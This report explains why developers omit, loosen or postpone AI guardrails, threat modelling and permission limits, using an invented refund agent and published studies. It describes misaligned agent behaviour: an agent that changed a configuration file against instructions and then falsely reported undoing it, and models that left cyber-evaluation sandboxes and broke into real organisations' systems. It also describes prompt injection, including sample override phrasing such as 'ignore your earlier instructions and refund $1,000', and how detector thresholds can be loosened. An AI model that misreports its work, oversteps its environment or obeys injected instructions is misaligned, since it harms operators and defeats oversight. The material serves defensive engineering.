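# Why developers skip AI guardrails, threat modelling and permission limits under deadline pressure

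## The three safeguards and what counts as skipping them

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. In the simplest applications, a web page sends the model a user's question and displays its answer. A bad answer from such an application does harm only if a person or another program acts on it.

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a database or an email service. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* counts a system as an agent only if the model controls the workflow, which excludes a chatbot whose model only writes replies. The model chooses a tool and asks to use it, which is known as a tool call. The surrounding software then runs the tool and returns the result to the model. This loop repeats until the model gives a final answer, an error stops it or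 it reaches a limit on the number of turns. A mistake partway through may delete a file or send a payment before the loop ends.

Developers have three common safeguards for AI systems. Guardrails check the model's inputs and outputs. Threat modelling means looking, before release, for ways the system could cause harm or be harmed. Scoped permissions limit the agent's access to what its task needs. Each takes time, and a team a few days from release has little to spare.

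### A refund agent, due on Friday

In an invented example, a team of four at an online shop must release a customer-support agent on Friday. The agent reads customer emails, looks up orders and issues refunds, with one tool for each job.

Anyone can write to the shop's address, so text from strangers goes straight to a model that can pay out money. This exposes the agent to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in content the agent reads in order to redirect it. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* describes these attacks as common and dangerous, and lists stealing private data as one of their aims. The company's practical guide gives an example that fits the shop, a message telling the agent to ignore its earlier instructions and refund $1,000 to the sender. Even without an attacker, the model may misread a complaint and refund the wrong order.

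### Guardrails

A guardrail is a check outside the main model that inspects an input, an output or a tool call and may block it. A guardrail library is ready-made software for adding these checks to an application. Developers add the checks while building the agent, and the checks run on live traffic for as long as it is in service. Some are fixed rules, such as a length limit or a list of forbidden patterns, and others are models that classify text. OpenAI lists classifiers for off-topic and malicious messages, filters for personal data in the output, and a risk rating for each tool based on whether it can write as well as read, whether its effects are reversible and how much money is at stake. For the refund agent, one guardrail would scan every incoming email for planted instructions, and another would hold any refund larger than the corresponding order.

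*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that both input and output guardrails miss some harmful content and stop some harmless content. It also reports that output checks take more time and computing because they must wait for the model's text. A false block is a harmless input or action that a safeguard stops, such as an email to the shop from a furious but honest customer.

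Classifiers have a more specific weakness. *AgentTrust* (2026), which proposes its own checking tool and so has a stake in the comparison, notes that Llama Guard, a widely used content classifier, judges a command that erases a whole disk by the surrounding text, not by the fact that it can't be undone. A classifier that reads refund requests would have the same problem, because a convincing false story looks much like a true one. OpenAI recommends pairing guardrails with strict access controls for this sort of reason.

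The word "guardrail" is also used more loosely for instructions written into the AI system itself, as in Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*. The distinction matters because a model may not follow its instructions. Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers of agent products at IBM for *The Perils of Agency*, and one said that because an agent can violate its rules, the constraints "are not really constraints".

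*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) compared an instruction with an outside check. Dhuri gave coding agents a 278-word rules file and placed a gate, a filter with no model in it, between the agents and a mock online service. Over 90 steps behind the gate, agents tried to cross a forbidden boundary in five, three times without the file and twice with it, and the gate blocked every attempt. When he removed the gate and gave the agents a neutral file of the same length, forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs. The experiment can't show whether the rules file changed anything, because the numbers are too small and, due to an error in Dhuri's script, agents with the file never met those boundaries without the gate. It does support the narrower conclusion that the gate blocked forbidden requests whether or not the agents had read the rules file.

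### Threat modelling

Threat modelling means working out, before release, what a team is building, what could go wrong, what to do about it and whether that was enough. These four questions open the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, which fifteen practising specialists signed. One of them, Shostack, builds his method on the same questions in *Threat Modeling*. The Threat Modeling Manifesto recommends early and frequent analysis in manageable pieces, because the threats a team finds should inform its later decisions on design and testing. Shostack adds that a team that starts from the architecture can work on the parts that matter most, instead of on whatever a penetration test (a commissioned attack) happens to find.

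A first threat model of the refund agent might take an afternoon. The agent reads strangers' text and can spend the shop's money. An email could carry a prompt injection, a customer could claim somebody else's order, or the agent could pay the same refund twice. The team could make the refund tool accept only an order number, send money only to the card used for the order, and refuse a second refund on the same order. They could then test these limits by sending the agent twenty dishonest emails and counting the refunds.

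Threat modelling produces a list of threats and some decisions, but it blocks nothing by itself. If a team spots the injection problem and changes nothing, it will release the agent with the problem still there. The Threat Modeling Manifesto calls this failure "Admiration for the Problem". The list will also miss any danger that nobody in the room thought of.

### Scoped permissions

A scoped permission is access limited to the actions, data and time that a task needs. Systems outside the agent enforce these limits. For example, when the agent requests a database record, the database checks the account the agent is using and allows or refuses the request, regardless of the model's reasons. Developers set the limits when they choose tools and create accounts, and have to revisit them whenever the task changes.

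OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software weaknesses, calls the opposite condition excessive agency. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* gives three causes: functions the task does not need, permissions broader than it requires, and too much freedom to act without a person's approval. Its main example is an assistant that summarises a user's email through a plugin that can also send messages. A malicious email tricks the model into searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding it to the attacker. Using a plugin that can only read email, giving it a login with read-only rights, or requiring a person to press "send" would each have prevented this. The weakness ranked sixth on OWASP's 2025 list for language-model applications and third on the 2026 list, according to ReversingLabs, a security vendor.

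The shop's agent needs to read the mailbox, read the order tables, and issue refunds up to the value of an order. It does not need to delete mail or edit orders, so its accounts should not allow either. Some software also hides forbidden tools from the model. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, does this when a tool is denied outright, according to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven such systems. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026), in guidance written with international partners, advises organisations to deploy agents incrementally, keep them to low-risk tasks and enforce strict privilege controls. Paying refunds to people who email the shop is not a low-risk task, so the privilege controls matter more.

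Permission limits cannot prevent every undeserved refund, because the agent must be able to issue refunds. If its account can refund up to the value of an order, it can still refund that amount to a customer who is not owed it.

The three safeguards are not interchangeable. Guardrails such as instructions and classifiers may fail to stop an action that would be impossible if the AI system lacked permission for it. Permission limits do not detect false claims, and a team that has done no threat modelling may not know which permissions to withhold or which claims to check.

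### Five forms of bypass

A bypass is a developer's decision to omit, disable, loosen, rubber-stamp or postpone an available safeguard.

The refund team could skip safeguards in all five forms within a week. On Monday they *omit* threat modelling, although one of them has run such sessions before. On Tuesday a developer finds that the agent's read-only database account lacks access to one table and *widens* the agent's permissions by switching it to the administrator's account. On Wednesday the email guardrail blocks three angry but honest test messages during a demonstration, so someone *disables* it. The agent still sends an approval prompt before each refund, asking a person to allow its next action. On Thursday the developer watching the trial run *rubber-stamps* forty of these prompts without opening an order. On Friday the team still hasn't added the rule that refunds go only to the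 original card, and *postpones* it with a ticket marked "after launch" that has no name or date.

Rubber-stamping fits the definition of skipping least well. Developers pay less attention to prompts as they repeat (approval fatigue), and this can happen without any decision to stop reading. It makes sense to count rubber-stamping as skipping once developers know they have stopped reading and keep approving.

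Postponing a safeguard is the form of skipping that people most easily defend, because the safeguard is still planned. Raghu Nandakumara, an executive at the security company Illumio, told Help Net Security that organisations put off locking an agent down until they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". The same article reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in which 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. The answers don't show whether the safeguards were available at the time or whether anybody chose to go without them, so the figure should not be read as a rate of bypass.

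### Ignorance, mistakes, exceptions and attacks

Four other things can leave the agent just as exposed. The first is ignorance. If nobody on the team has heard of guardrail libraries, nobody has decided against using one, and the remedy is to tell the team about them. The second is an honest configuration mistake, where the team wanted the safeguard and believes it is in place. For example, a developer means to give the agent a read-only account but pastes in the wrong password. Both can become a bypass. If she notices the wrong password on Thursday but leaves it until after the release, she has widened a permission from Thursday on.

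A recorded exception is a written decision to go without a safeguard, with an owner, a reason and an end date. Suppose the team lead writes and signs a note saying that the agent will launch without the email guardrail until the 14th, because a person will approve every refund until then. The guardrail is still missing, as it was on Wednesday, but other people can find the decision, dispute it and see when it has expired. Friday's ticket had no owner or end date, and it gave a reason only on a generous reading.

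The last is an outsider's attack on the safeguard. Security writers often say an attacker has "bypassed" a guardrail by wording a message so that the classifier lets it through. In that case the attacker defeated a safeguard the team had kept. That reflects how good the guardrail was and may have had nothing to do with deadlines.

These distinctions help, although real accounts do not fit them neatly. Of the 35 developers whom Lee and colleagues interviewed, nine described putting off protective work under time pressure, which is postponement if a usable safeguard existed. Nine said agents were too new for their organisations to have established practices, expertise or clear responsibilities, which is closer to ignorance. Thirteen struggled because mature controls did not yet exist, so there was no safeguard to bypass. Fifteen described risks in components that other teams had built, or that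 they saw as outside their own job. In those cases, it may be hard to identify anyone who made a decision about the safeguard. The counts show that there are explanations other than time pressure, but not how common each situation is elsewhere, because the groups can overlap and the sample is one company's developers, all of whom had already worked on such risks.

### Two hard cases

A developer can switch off an agent's approval prompts but still run it inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and systems the agent can reach. Dhuri deliberately ran four coding agents this way, under a low-privilege user account in a container that could connect only to the model vendor and his mock service. In Codex CLI, switching off the prompts also removed the tool's own sandbox, so the container had to serve as its sandbox instead.

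This counts as a bypass under the definition because the prompts were available and Dhuri disabled them. It was also a reasonable thing to do. "Bypass" describes what a developer did to a safeguard, while whether the result is dangerous depends on what the prompts would have caught that the sandbox does not. A sandbox can contain the damage from a deleted file, but it is less good at protecting whatever somebody has left inside it. Dhuri's setup left four companies' API keys (passwords that programs use) where every agent could read them, and in one run an agent printed all four, though no run used another vendor's key. That exposure came from an honest mistake rather than the deliberate bypass. The refund team could likewise test overnight with prompts off, using invented orders and a fake payment service, at very little risk. Keeping the prompts off in the live shop on Friday would be a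 new decision because real money would be involved.

In the other case, the guardrail is already off in a template that the team copied from a public repository. Such copying is common. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) analysed 10,008 public repositories containing configuration files for coding agents and found an exact-duplicate rate of 10.1% after adjusting for forks (copies that the hosting site records as copies). That figure covers duplicates of every kind and does not show how many had a protection switched off.

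If nobody on the team knew about the setting, the team has not bypassed the guardrail. Whoever wrote the template may have, perhaps for a demonstration in which it did no harm, and that decision then affected people who had no part in it. Once a team member reads the line that turns the guardrail off and leaves it unchanged, the team has also chosen to keep the guardrail off. An opt-out default, which keeps a protection on unless someone turns it off, would have changed the outcome for a team that never checks. Researchers who scan public repositories can count how many guardrails are off, but the files will rarely show whether anyone chose that.

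## Guardrail libraries left out, loosened or switched off

The invented refund team switched off its email guardrail because it had blocked three honest customers in a demonstration. Some guardrails are that inaccurate, but not all, so whether the team made a mistake depends on which kind it had and on what else would have stopped a stranger from getting the shop's money by email.

### One email through the library

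Suppose an honest customer writes, "Ignore what your system says about the delivery. The kettle never came. Refund order 4417." Attackers also often begin with "ignore".

NeMo Guardrails, an open-source library from the chip maker NVIDIA, sits between an application and its model. Its checks are called rails, and NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* gives the order in which they run. An input rail inspects the message before the model receives it and can allow, alter or reject it. If the rail rejects the email, the library sends a safe reply that the team wrote in advance, and the model never runs. If the email passes, retrieval rails can filter any documents the application adds to the prompt, such as the shop's returns policy, and dialog rails can steer what the agent does next.

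The model now generates tool calls to look up order 4417 and refund it. Execution rails check the inputs and outputs of tool calls. The shop could use one to compare the refund with the price of the kettle, though the team would have to write that rule. After the refund, an output rail checks the agent's reply and can allow it, block it or edit it, for example to remove another customer's address. If the rail blocks the whole reply, the customer receives a stock message even though her money is already on its way, because blocking the reply does not undo the earlier steps.

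Input rails check the user's message, but the refund agent fetches its mail with a tool, so an email may arrive as a tool result, which execution rails check. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* describes input and output rails as the most common. A team that sets up only those two can still let strangers' emails reach the model unchecked.

Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, a paid service from Amazon's cloud business AWS, checks both the input to a model and the model's response. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the service compares the input with all of the team's policies in parallel to save time. If the input violates a policy, the service discards the model's output and returns the team's blocked message. Otherwise, it evaluates the response, then delivers it, replaces it or masks the sensitive parts.

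A guardrail that fails can also make an application unavailable. The AI gateway from Redpanda, a software company, rejects any request whose guardrail evaluation it can't complete. This keeps unchecked text away from the model, but a shop whose customer service runs through the gateway loses that service whenever the guardrail is down.

### Delay, fees and integration work

A single guardrail check is quick. *RealGuard* (2026), which proposes its own guardrail, timed plain classification at 29 to 68 milliseconds per input, depending on model size. Writing an explanation that an auditor could read added 218 to 245 milliseconds. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026), which also promotes its own design, measured average times of 22 to 85 milliseconds for three kinds of guardrail.

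The kettle refund needs about four checks (the email, the order record, the refund and the reply), so at the slow end of *RealGuard*'s range the customer waits an extra quarter of a second. A coding agent that runs fifty checks in sequence would take between 1.5 and 3.4 seconds longer, plus another 11 or 12 seconds if each check came with an explanation. Such a delay hardly matters in a ten-minute task, though it matters more in a live conversation.

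Fees look like a weak reason to skip a guardrail. AWS charges for each type of policy a team configures, whether or not the checks block anything. A guardrail saves the price of the model call only if it blocks the input, before the model runs. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, a third-party guide, AWS cut the price of content filters by 80% in December 2024, to $0.15 per 1,000 text units, the units in which it bills text. If an email and its reply came to ten units, filtering 10,000 emails and their replies would cost $15.

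Integration work is harder to estimate. A team using NeMo Guardrails has to write and test a configuration that covers the models, prompts, rails, conversation flows and any custom actions. The work also continues after release. AWS, for example, automatically updates the models behind its filters and advises customers to keep testing. A shared gateway can reduce the effort. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* describes one where developers define the rails once and the gateway applies them to agents' tool calls. This should help a company with twenty agents more than a team of four with one. Nobody seems to have measured how many hours integration takes, but those hours may well decide whether a team with a Friday deadline adds guardrails.

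### How false blocks add up

Let *f* be the false-block rate, the chance that a check stops a harmless item. The item passes with probability 1 − *f*. If a task involves *n* checks and their errors are independent, everything passes with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*. The chance of at least one false block is therefore

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

| False-block rate per check | Refund with 4 checks | Coding task with 50 checks |
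|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 5% |
| 1% | 4% | 39% |
| 5% | 19% | 92% |
| 30% | 76% | almost 100% |

A classifier with an error rate of only 1% is tolerable for the refund agent, but it would interrupt about two in five of the long coding tasks.

Real errors are not independent, and data from *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) show how much that matters. Liu tested fifteen prompt injection detectors on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. For 97 tasks, Liu ran the correct tool calls with no attack and no model involved, so all 339 tool outputs were harmless and every alarm was false. ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of the outputs, enough to stop 69.1% of the tasks. With an average of 3.5 outputs per task, the formula gives a similar figure of 71%. Meta's Prompt Guard 1 flagged 31.9% of the outputs, for which the formula gives 74%, but only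 53.6% of the tasks were stopped.

That gap arises partly because tasks differ in length and partly because false alarms cluster in the same tasks. Clustering leaves more tasks unaffected, but it is worse for users whose tasks trigger the alarms. Another detector, PIGuard, gave its maximum score of 1.00 to a tool's harmless message confirming a new password. A user who tried again would get the same message and presumably be blocked again.

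False-alarm rates varied widely between detectors, from zero to 78.5% on AgentDojo and from zero to 93.1% on τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. The two versions of Prompt Guard 2, Meta's 2025 successor to Prompt Guard 1, stayed at or below 0.6% on both. A detector's false-alarm rate on ordinary prose did not predict its rate on these benchmarks. ProtectAI v2 flagged 1.2% of business emails but 66.9% of the outputs in τ-bench. If the refund team had tested that detector on old emails, it would have expected few false alarms on output from the order database.

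Other benchmarks fall within the same wide range. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) found that Llama Guard rejected 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts, or 1.83%. At that rate, fifty independent checks per task would interrupt 60% of tasks. *WARD* (2026) ran guard models beside web-browsing agents on 802 test tasks. Two existing guards raised false alarms on 7.2% and 13.1% of steps and lowered the agent's performance by 5.9% and 7.9%, while the paper's own guards stayed near 0.25% and barely reduced performance. *LivePI* (2026) reports that its two-layer defence sent 8 of 899 ordinary tool calls to review and blocked one. The best results in *WARD* and *LivePI* come from the systems those papers introduce, so a team should expect somewhat worse results on its own data.

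False blocks reduce the number of tasks agents complete, although some interrupted tasks would have failed anyway or might resume once a person releases the block. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested guardrails on agents that act in a physical or simulated space. The agent completed 61.87% of safe tasks without a guardrail and 59.20% with Llama Guard checking its inputs. It completed 45.15% with a stricter guardrail that checked its plans and wrongly flagged 26.76% of harmless cases.

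### Ways around the false blocks

A team that finds its guardrail blocking legitimate requests two days before a deadline has several ways to ship on time, and most of them keep a guardrail in the design, at least in name.

A team can leave the guardrail library for a later version. This avoids the delay and the false blocks but also removes all of the library's protection. Nobody learns what the guardrail would have caught, so the team will have no more evidence for adding it later.

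The refund team can raise the threshold. A detector gives each text a score and flags those above a set level, so raising that level reduces both correct and false alarms. How much protection is lost depends on the detector, and it can be nearly all of it. On a set of AgentDojo outputs that included real injections, PIGuard at its default setting caught 73% of the injections and flagged 20% of the harmless outputs. When Liu set the threshold so that only 1% of harmless outputs raised an alarm, PIGuard caught 2% of the injections. The team could make that change in a minute, and the guardrail would keep running, logging and costing money while stopping almost no injections. Liu also found that stripping the field names from the tool outputs before PIGuard read them cut false alarms from 20% to 6.7% with no loss of detection, although 6.7% is still a lot for an agent that makes many calls.

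A team can check only inputs to avoid delaying the reply, but Redpanda points out that nothing then evaluates the responses. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* recommends adding output checks because some attacks look harmless in the prompt and become apparent only in the action that follows. A polite request for a refund on somebody else's order is one example. Teams can also narrow the input check. AWS lets developers apply it to the user's own words and leave out search results and conversation history. That is reasonable for a chatbot that uses only company documents, but dangerous for an agent that retrieves text written by strangers.

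Even if developers keep the output check, it may not block all of a streamed reply. Redpanda's gateway generally holds each batch of text until the guardrail has allowed it, but if a later batch fails, the user has already received the earlier ones.

A team can also set a guardrail to log without blocking. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a detect mode in which the guardrail reports what it finds but takes no action. AWS offers this as a way to find false positives before deployment, and it is probably the best option for a team with two days left. Customers notice no change, and by the following week the team has a false-block rate measured on its own traffic. Until the team turns blocking on, however, attacks are logged but not stopped. If nobody has set a date for that, detect mode becomes a way of postponing it.

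Finally, it can write the rule into the model's instructions, which takes one sentence and produces no false blocks, but doesn't enforce anything. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, searched 16,586 problem reports about AI coding tools and confirmed 547 safety failures, rating 326 of them high or critical. In one, a developer asked an agent to patch a live system and told it "Do NOT modify any existing code, only ADD new code." The agent changed a configuration file anyway, the system failed to start, and the agent then wrongly reported that it had reversed the change. Because the researchers collected failures, their counts can't show how often agents obey. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) reports that, on one benchmark of customer-service agents, 52% of runs with GPT-4o violated a security or safety requirement, compared with 20% with the newer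 GPT-5. Later models may well do better, but a shop that pays out money would still want to know what happens in the runs that violate a requirement.

### How common guardrails are

Nobody appears to have published a count of real applications whose developers loosened or switched off an available guardrail, though there are figures on related questions.

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, reviewed 100 peer-reviewed papers on agents that do security work, such as finding vulnerabilities or testing networks. They found a guardrail or policy-enforcement layer in 13 of them, using a broad category that includes audit trails and a benchmark of attacks on agents. These are also research systems, and a researcher who wants to show that an agent can find a bug has little reason to build in protection for customers. The 13% gives some indication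 of what security researchers consider part of an agent's design, but it isn't a reliable estimate of how many products have guardrails.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 deployed agents and found no documented guardrails for nine of them. Of 13 agents sold to enterprises, seven came with options for setting up guardrails but no documented sandboxing or containment. That leaves the work to the customer's own developers, who may be doing it in the week before a release. Because these counts rely on documentation, they may miss guardrails that vendors don't describe and include some that customers never turn on.

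*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026) examines 157 open-source agent projects, each with at least 100 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-hosting site GitHub. Researchers can see from a project's code whether it includes a check, but not whether a company that deployed the project left the check on.

The remaining evidence comes from surveys by firms with an interest in the answer. *The Governance Gap* (2026) reports a survey that the investment firm Georgian ran with the research company NewtonX. Of 252 technical decision-makers at business-software companies, 75% said they had human approval gates, 40% said they had lists of permitted actions and 29% said they had rules that software enforces automatically. Only 6% said they had no guardrails. The survey had no question about guardrail libraries, and its definition of "guardrail" included human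 approval. An organisation could also report having a safeguard that covered only one of its ten agents.

Aikido's *State of AI in Security & Development* (2026) gives the most direct figure on what developers do after false alarms. Aikido, which sells security tools, surveyed 450 developers, security leaders and application-security engineers in Europe and the United States. Two thirds said that false positives had led them to bypass security, dismiss findings or delay fixes. Aikido also estimates that engineers lose 15% of their time to sorting through alerts. The question covered security tools in general, which mostly give warnings about code, and the two-thirds figure combines ignoring a single warning with bypassing a check altogether. The figure makes the refund team's Wednesday believable but doesn't show how often such cases occur. It also suggests that deadlines are only part of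 the explanation, because repeated false alarms can wear out even a team that has plenty of time.

### When a guardrail deserves to go

Some of these teams were arguably right. At its default setting, ProtectAI v2 would stop more than two thirds of harmless AgentDojo tasks. With the threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 0.5% of the injections there. No setting makes it a useful filter for an agent doing such tasks, so a team that removes it loses very little. Keeping it might even do harm if developers relied on it enough to give the agent wider permissions.

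This is an argument against a particular detector, though, and teams under pressure tend to apply it to all guardrails. In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) compared five commercial and open products, including one from their own employer, Enkrypt AI, and concluded that stronger security often reduces usability. That holds whenever a team makes a single detector more sensitive, but much less well when a team compares different detectors. Horizon-Labs' detector caught the most injections on both of Liu's agent benchmarks, and it raised false alarms on none of the AgentDojo outputs and 0.7% of those from τ-bench. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 82% of the injections on AgentDojo and all of them on τ-bench. Liu used fixed attacks from public collections, and an attacker who studied the detector would get more past it. Even so, a team whose guardrail blocks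 honest customers should try another one before concluding that guardrails don't work.

Some rules do not need a classifier. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* found that fixed rules could enforce 74% of the requirements it analysed, and that 95% of those needed only simple, lightweight checks, mainly on the values passed to a tool. For example, a rule that no refund can be larger than the order can be enforced without interpreting the customer's message.

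If only a mediocre guardrail is available, its value depends on what else limits the damage. Suppose that one email in 10,000 is an attack, and that the guardrail catches 70% of attacks and flags 1% of honest emails. If staff time costs $2 per flagged email, checking the flags costs about $200 per 10,000 emails. If the refund tool can pay only the original card, and never more than the order total, a successful attack might cost the shop $80. The guardrail then saves $56 on average, less than the staff time costs, so the team would be right to drop it. If the agent's account can send any amount to anyone, and an attacker takes $1,000, the same guardrail saves $700 on average and is worth keeping. If it flagged only 0.1% of honest emails, the staff time would cost about $20 and the guardrail would save more than that in both cases.

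These numbers are invented, and a real team would need its own. It can measure the false-block rate within days by running the guardrail in detect mode. To estimate the cost of a successful attack, and to judge whether anything else would stop one, the team has to do threat modelling on its own system.

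## Threat modelling skipped or done after the design is fixed

The refund team could draw up a short threat model on a whiteboard to see what a deceptive email could make the agent do.

### A threat model of the refund agent

The team starts with the data flow, the path information takes through the system. Emails and order records go into the model. Refund requests go out to the payment service, and replies go to the customer.

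Next, the team marks where untrusted content enters, meaning anything that people outside the shop can write. The email is the obvious place. The order record is easier to miss because it comes from the shop's own database, but the model also reads the parts that customers typed, such as the delivery note. A guardrail that scans only emails would miss an attacker who puts instructions in the delivery note and then sends an innocent email about the order.

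The team then lists four threats, most of which have already come up, and works out how responding to each would change the design.

| What could go wrong | Response | Effect on the design |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt injection in an email tells the agent to refund $1,000 to a new card | The refund tool accepts only an order number and takes the card and the amount from the order record | Changes the refund tool and everything that calls it |
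| A customer asks for a refund on somebody else's order | Customers log in to request a refund, and the agent can look up only their own orders | Adds a login and changes how the agent finds orders |
| The payment service answers slowly, so the agent tries again and pays twice | The payment service rejects a second refund with the same order number | Adds one field to the request |
| A customer falsely claims that the kettle never came | The shop accepts the loss up to $100, and a person decides larger claims | Adds a queue for larger claims |

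On Monday, before anyone has written the refund tool, the team can restrict it by adding one sentence to the specification. By Thursday, the tool accepts a card number and an amount, the model's instructions describe both fields, and forty tests use them. To restrict the tool then, the team would have to change all of that and test it again. Changing the login is harder still if another team runs the website.

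A threat model is therefore much less useful on Thursday, but the team could still respond to it by setting a daily limit on the payment account, or by launching an agent that answers questions about orders and leaves refunds to staff.

### What agents add

An ordinary refund form also deals with strangers, a database and a payment service, but its code determines what happens and treats the customer's words as data to store or display. A language model receives the developer's instructions and the customer's words together as text, and either can affect what it does next. An email passed to the model may therefore carry commands as well as data, so the team has to trace its possible effects through every tool the model can call.

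The model also chooses its tools at run time. With three tools and ten calls, there are 3^10, or 59,049, possible sequences, far too many to examine one by one. It is more practical to identify the worst request each tool would carry out, whatever calls came before it. A refund tool that takes the card from the order record can't refund a stranger's card in any of those sequences.

Finally, an agent can do harm when nobody is attacking it, as with the double refund. In October, the US government agencies NIST, NSA and CISA defined this kind of event as a control incident in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). In a control incident, an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions, which neither the operator nor an adversary directed, and these compromise the limits its operator has set. Prompt injection doesn't count, as The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent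 Goes Off-Script* points out, because an adversary gave the instruction. The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but the distinction is also useful to a small shop, because a team that only asks who might attack the agent is unlikely to think of the double refund.

STRIDE, a checklist that Microsoft engineers devised in the late 1990s, has this gap. Its letters stand for six types of threat:

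- spoofing (pretending to be someone else)
- tampering (changing data or code)
- repudiation (denying something that happened)
- information disclosure
- denial of service (making a system unavailable)
- elevation of privilege (gaining rights one should not have)

A claim on someone else's order is spoofing, and the false story about the kettle is repudiation. The injected refund is roughly elevation of privilege, because a stranger gains use of the shop's payment account. The double refund doesn't fit any of the six, which all describe what an attacker does or achieves.

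The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published MAESTRO, a threat-modelling scheme for AI agents, in February 2025. It divides an agent system into seven layers: the model, its data, the framework that runs the agent, the infrastructure, evaluation and monitoring, security and compliance, and the surrounding ecosystem of users and other agents. A team looks for threats in each layer, then for ways a failure in one layer could spread to another. The attack through the delivery note, for example, starts in the data layer, passes through the model and ends with a tool call in the framework.

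*Securing Agentic AI* (2025), which applied MAESTRO to a network-monitoring agent, argues that STRIDE can't follow a threat through an agent's memory, planning and use of tools. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of attacks on language-model systems, kept STRIDE but reinterpreted each threat type for those systems. The review also shows why a team can't simply copy a general list of threats. It gave token wasting a higher severity score in one scenario than in its general list, because the attacker there needed no special access. The refund agent is similarly exposed, since anyone can email it.

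For a team of four with one afternoon, STRIDE is probably enough if they also ask what the agent could do wrong by itself. MAESTRO is worth the extra time when several agents share memory or pass work to one another.

### Why teams drop it

Threat modelling produces no working feature. In a demonstration, the agent can read an email and pay a refund whether or not the team has modelled the threats. If a developer breaks the refund tool, automated tests will probably show it within minutes, but they don't check whether anyone discussed what the tool should refuse to do. A compulsory review before release could check this.

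Threat modelling also takes expertise that many teams lack. Before agents were in wide use, *AsIf* (2024) asked 12 industry participants about threat modelling for industrial automation devices. Nine found it challenging or very challenging to identify the ways an attacker could get in, and more than half said the same of keeping their security knowledge up to date. Participants considered ranking the threats and validating the results the least complex steps. A team without a specialist may therefore struggle at the start, and a developer who trusts her own judgement of the risks may see no need for a meeting.

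*Human-Centered Threat Modeling in Practice* (2025) describes obstacles besides a lack of time and expertise. It studied people who work out threats to particular communities, and they reported struggling to get long-term funding, institutional support and clear ways to act on what they found. The refund team would have trouble acting on its findings if it discovered that customers needed to log in but the team had no say over the website. After this happens a few times, people may reasonably stop holding the sessions, even when they have time.

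These studies explain why threat modelling is difficult, but they can't show how often teams skip it or how often a deadline is the reason. *Threat Modeling of Cyber-Physical Systems in Practice* (2021), which also predates today's agents, interviewed eleven experts who already did threat modelling. *Challenges in Developing Secure Software* (2025) drew on 19 interviews with specialists from twelve German software companies, and warns that the sample doesn't support statistical generalisation or causal claims. The nine IBM developers who told Lee and colleagues that they had put off protective work under time pressure provide more direct evidence, but they were not speaking only of threat modelling.

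### The internet connection nobody checked

In a cyber evaluation, an AI company gives a model a hacking exercise, usually in a sealed environment, to find out how dangerous its skills are. In 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that a model had gone outside such an exercise and broken into real organisations' systems. All three had used the same outside evaluator, Irregular.

The fullest account from an AI company is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July. Anthropic's prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines could reach the internet, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew. Anthropic found three incidents after reviewing 141,006 test runs, and in September it added a fourth, which dated from January. Gold (2026), in *An AI model from Meta also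 hacked another company during testing*, reported on 5 August that Meta attributed its own incident to a misconfiguration by Irregular. On 18 September, Google confirmed three break-ins, all from May, according to Sabin (2026) in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*.

The unchecked assumption was that the environment had no connection to the internet. Someone could have tested this before each evaluation by trying to reach an outside website. Watching the models in trial runs would have been a poor substitute. In Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the company puts the incidents at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of turns into a run. If runs are independent, the chance of seeing at least one incident in 1,000 trial runs is below

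1 − 0.9999^1000 ≈ 10%

Irregular had done threat modelling. Its work and its partners' had identified a dishonest employee stealing company data as a risk worth testing, and Irregular built an exercise around it. But neither Irregular's account nor Anthropic's July post describes a similar analysis of the test environment. Anthropic explains that environments containing only fictional scenarios may look low-risk because "nothing inside them is real". In this case the danger came from the agent, so a team that looked only for outside attackers could easily have missed it.

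Irregular had also assumed that nobody owned the name of an invented company in one exercise. It normally checks such names against existing companies and websites, but this time it missed a real domain. It now plans to check before each run, since anyone can register a matching domain after the first review.

Irregular says the issue originated in a single evaluation scenario, but Anthropic describes three and reports a shared name in only one of them. If Anthropic's account is right, checking names better would not have prevented the other two incidents, while testing the internet connection could have prevented all three.

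None of these accounts gives time pressure as a cause. Irregular mentions only as background that its evaluations typically have a turnaround of 48 to 72 hours. An unnamed source told Gold that evaluations had become more complex, which left room for mistakes, and another told Sabin that Irregular and the AI companies "weren't fully aligned" on procedures and safeguards.

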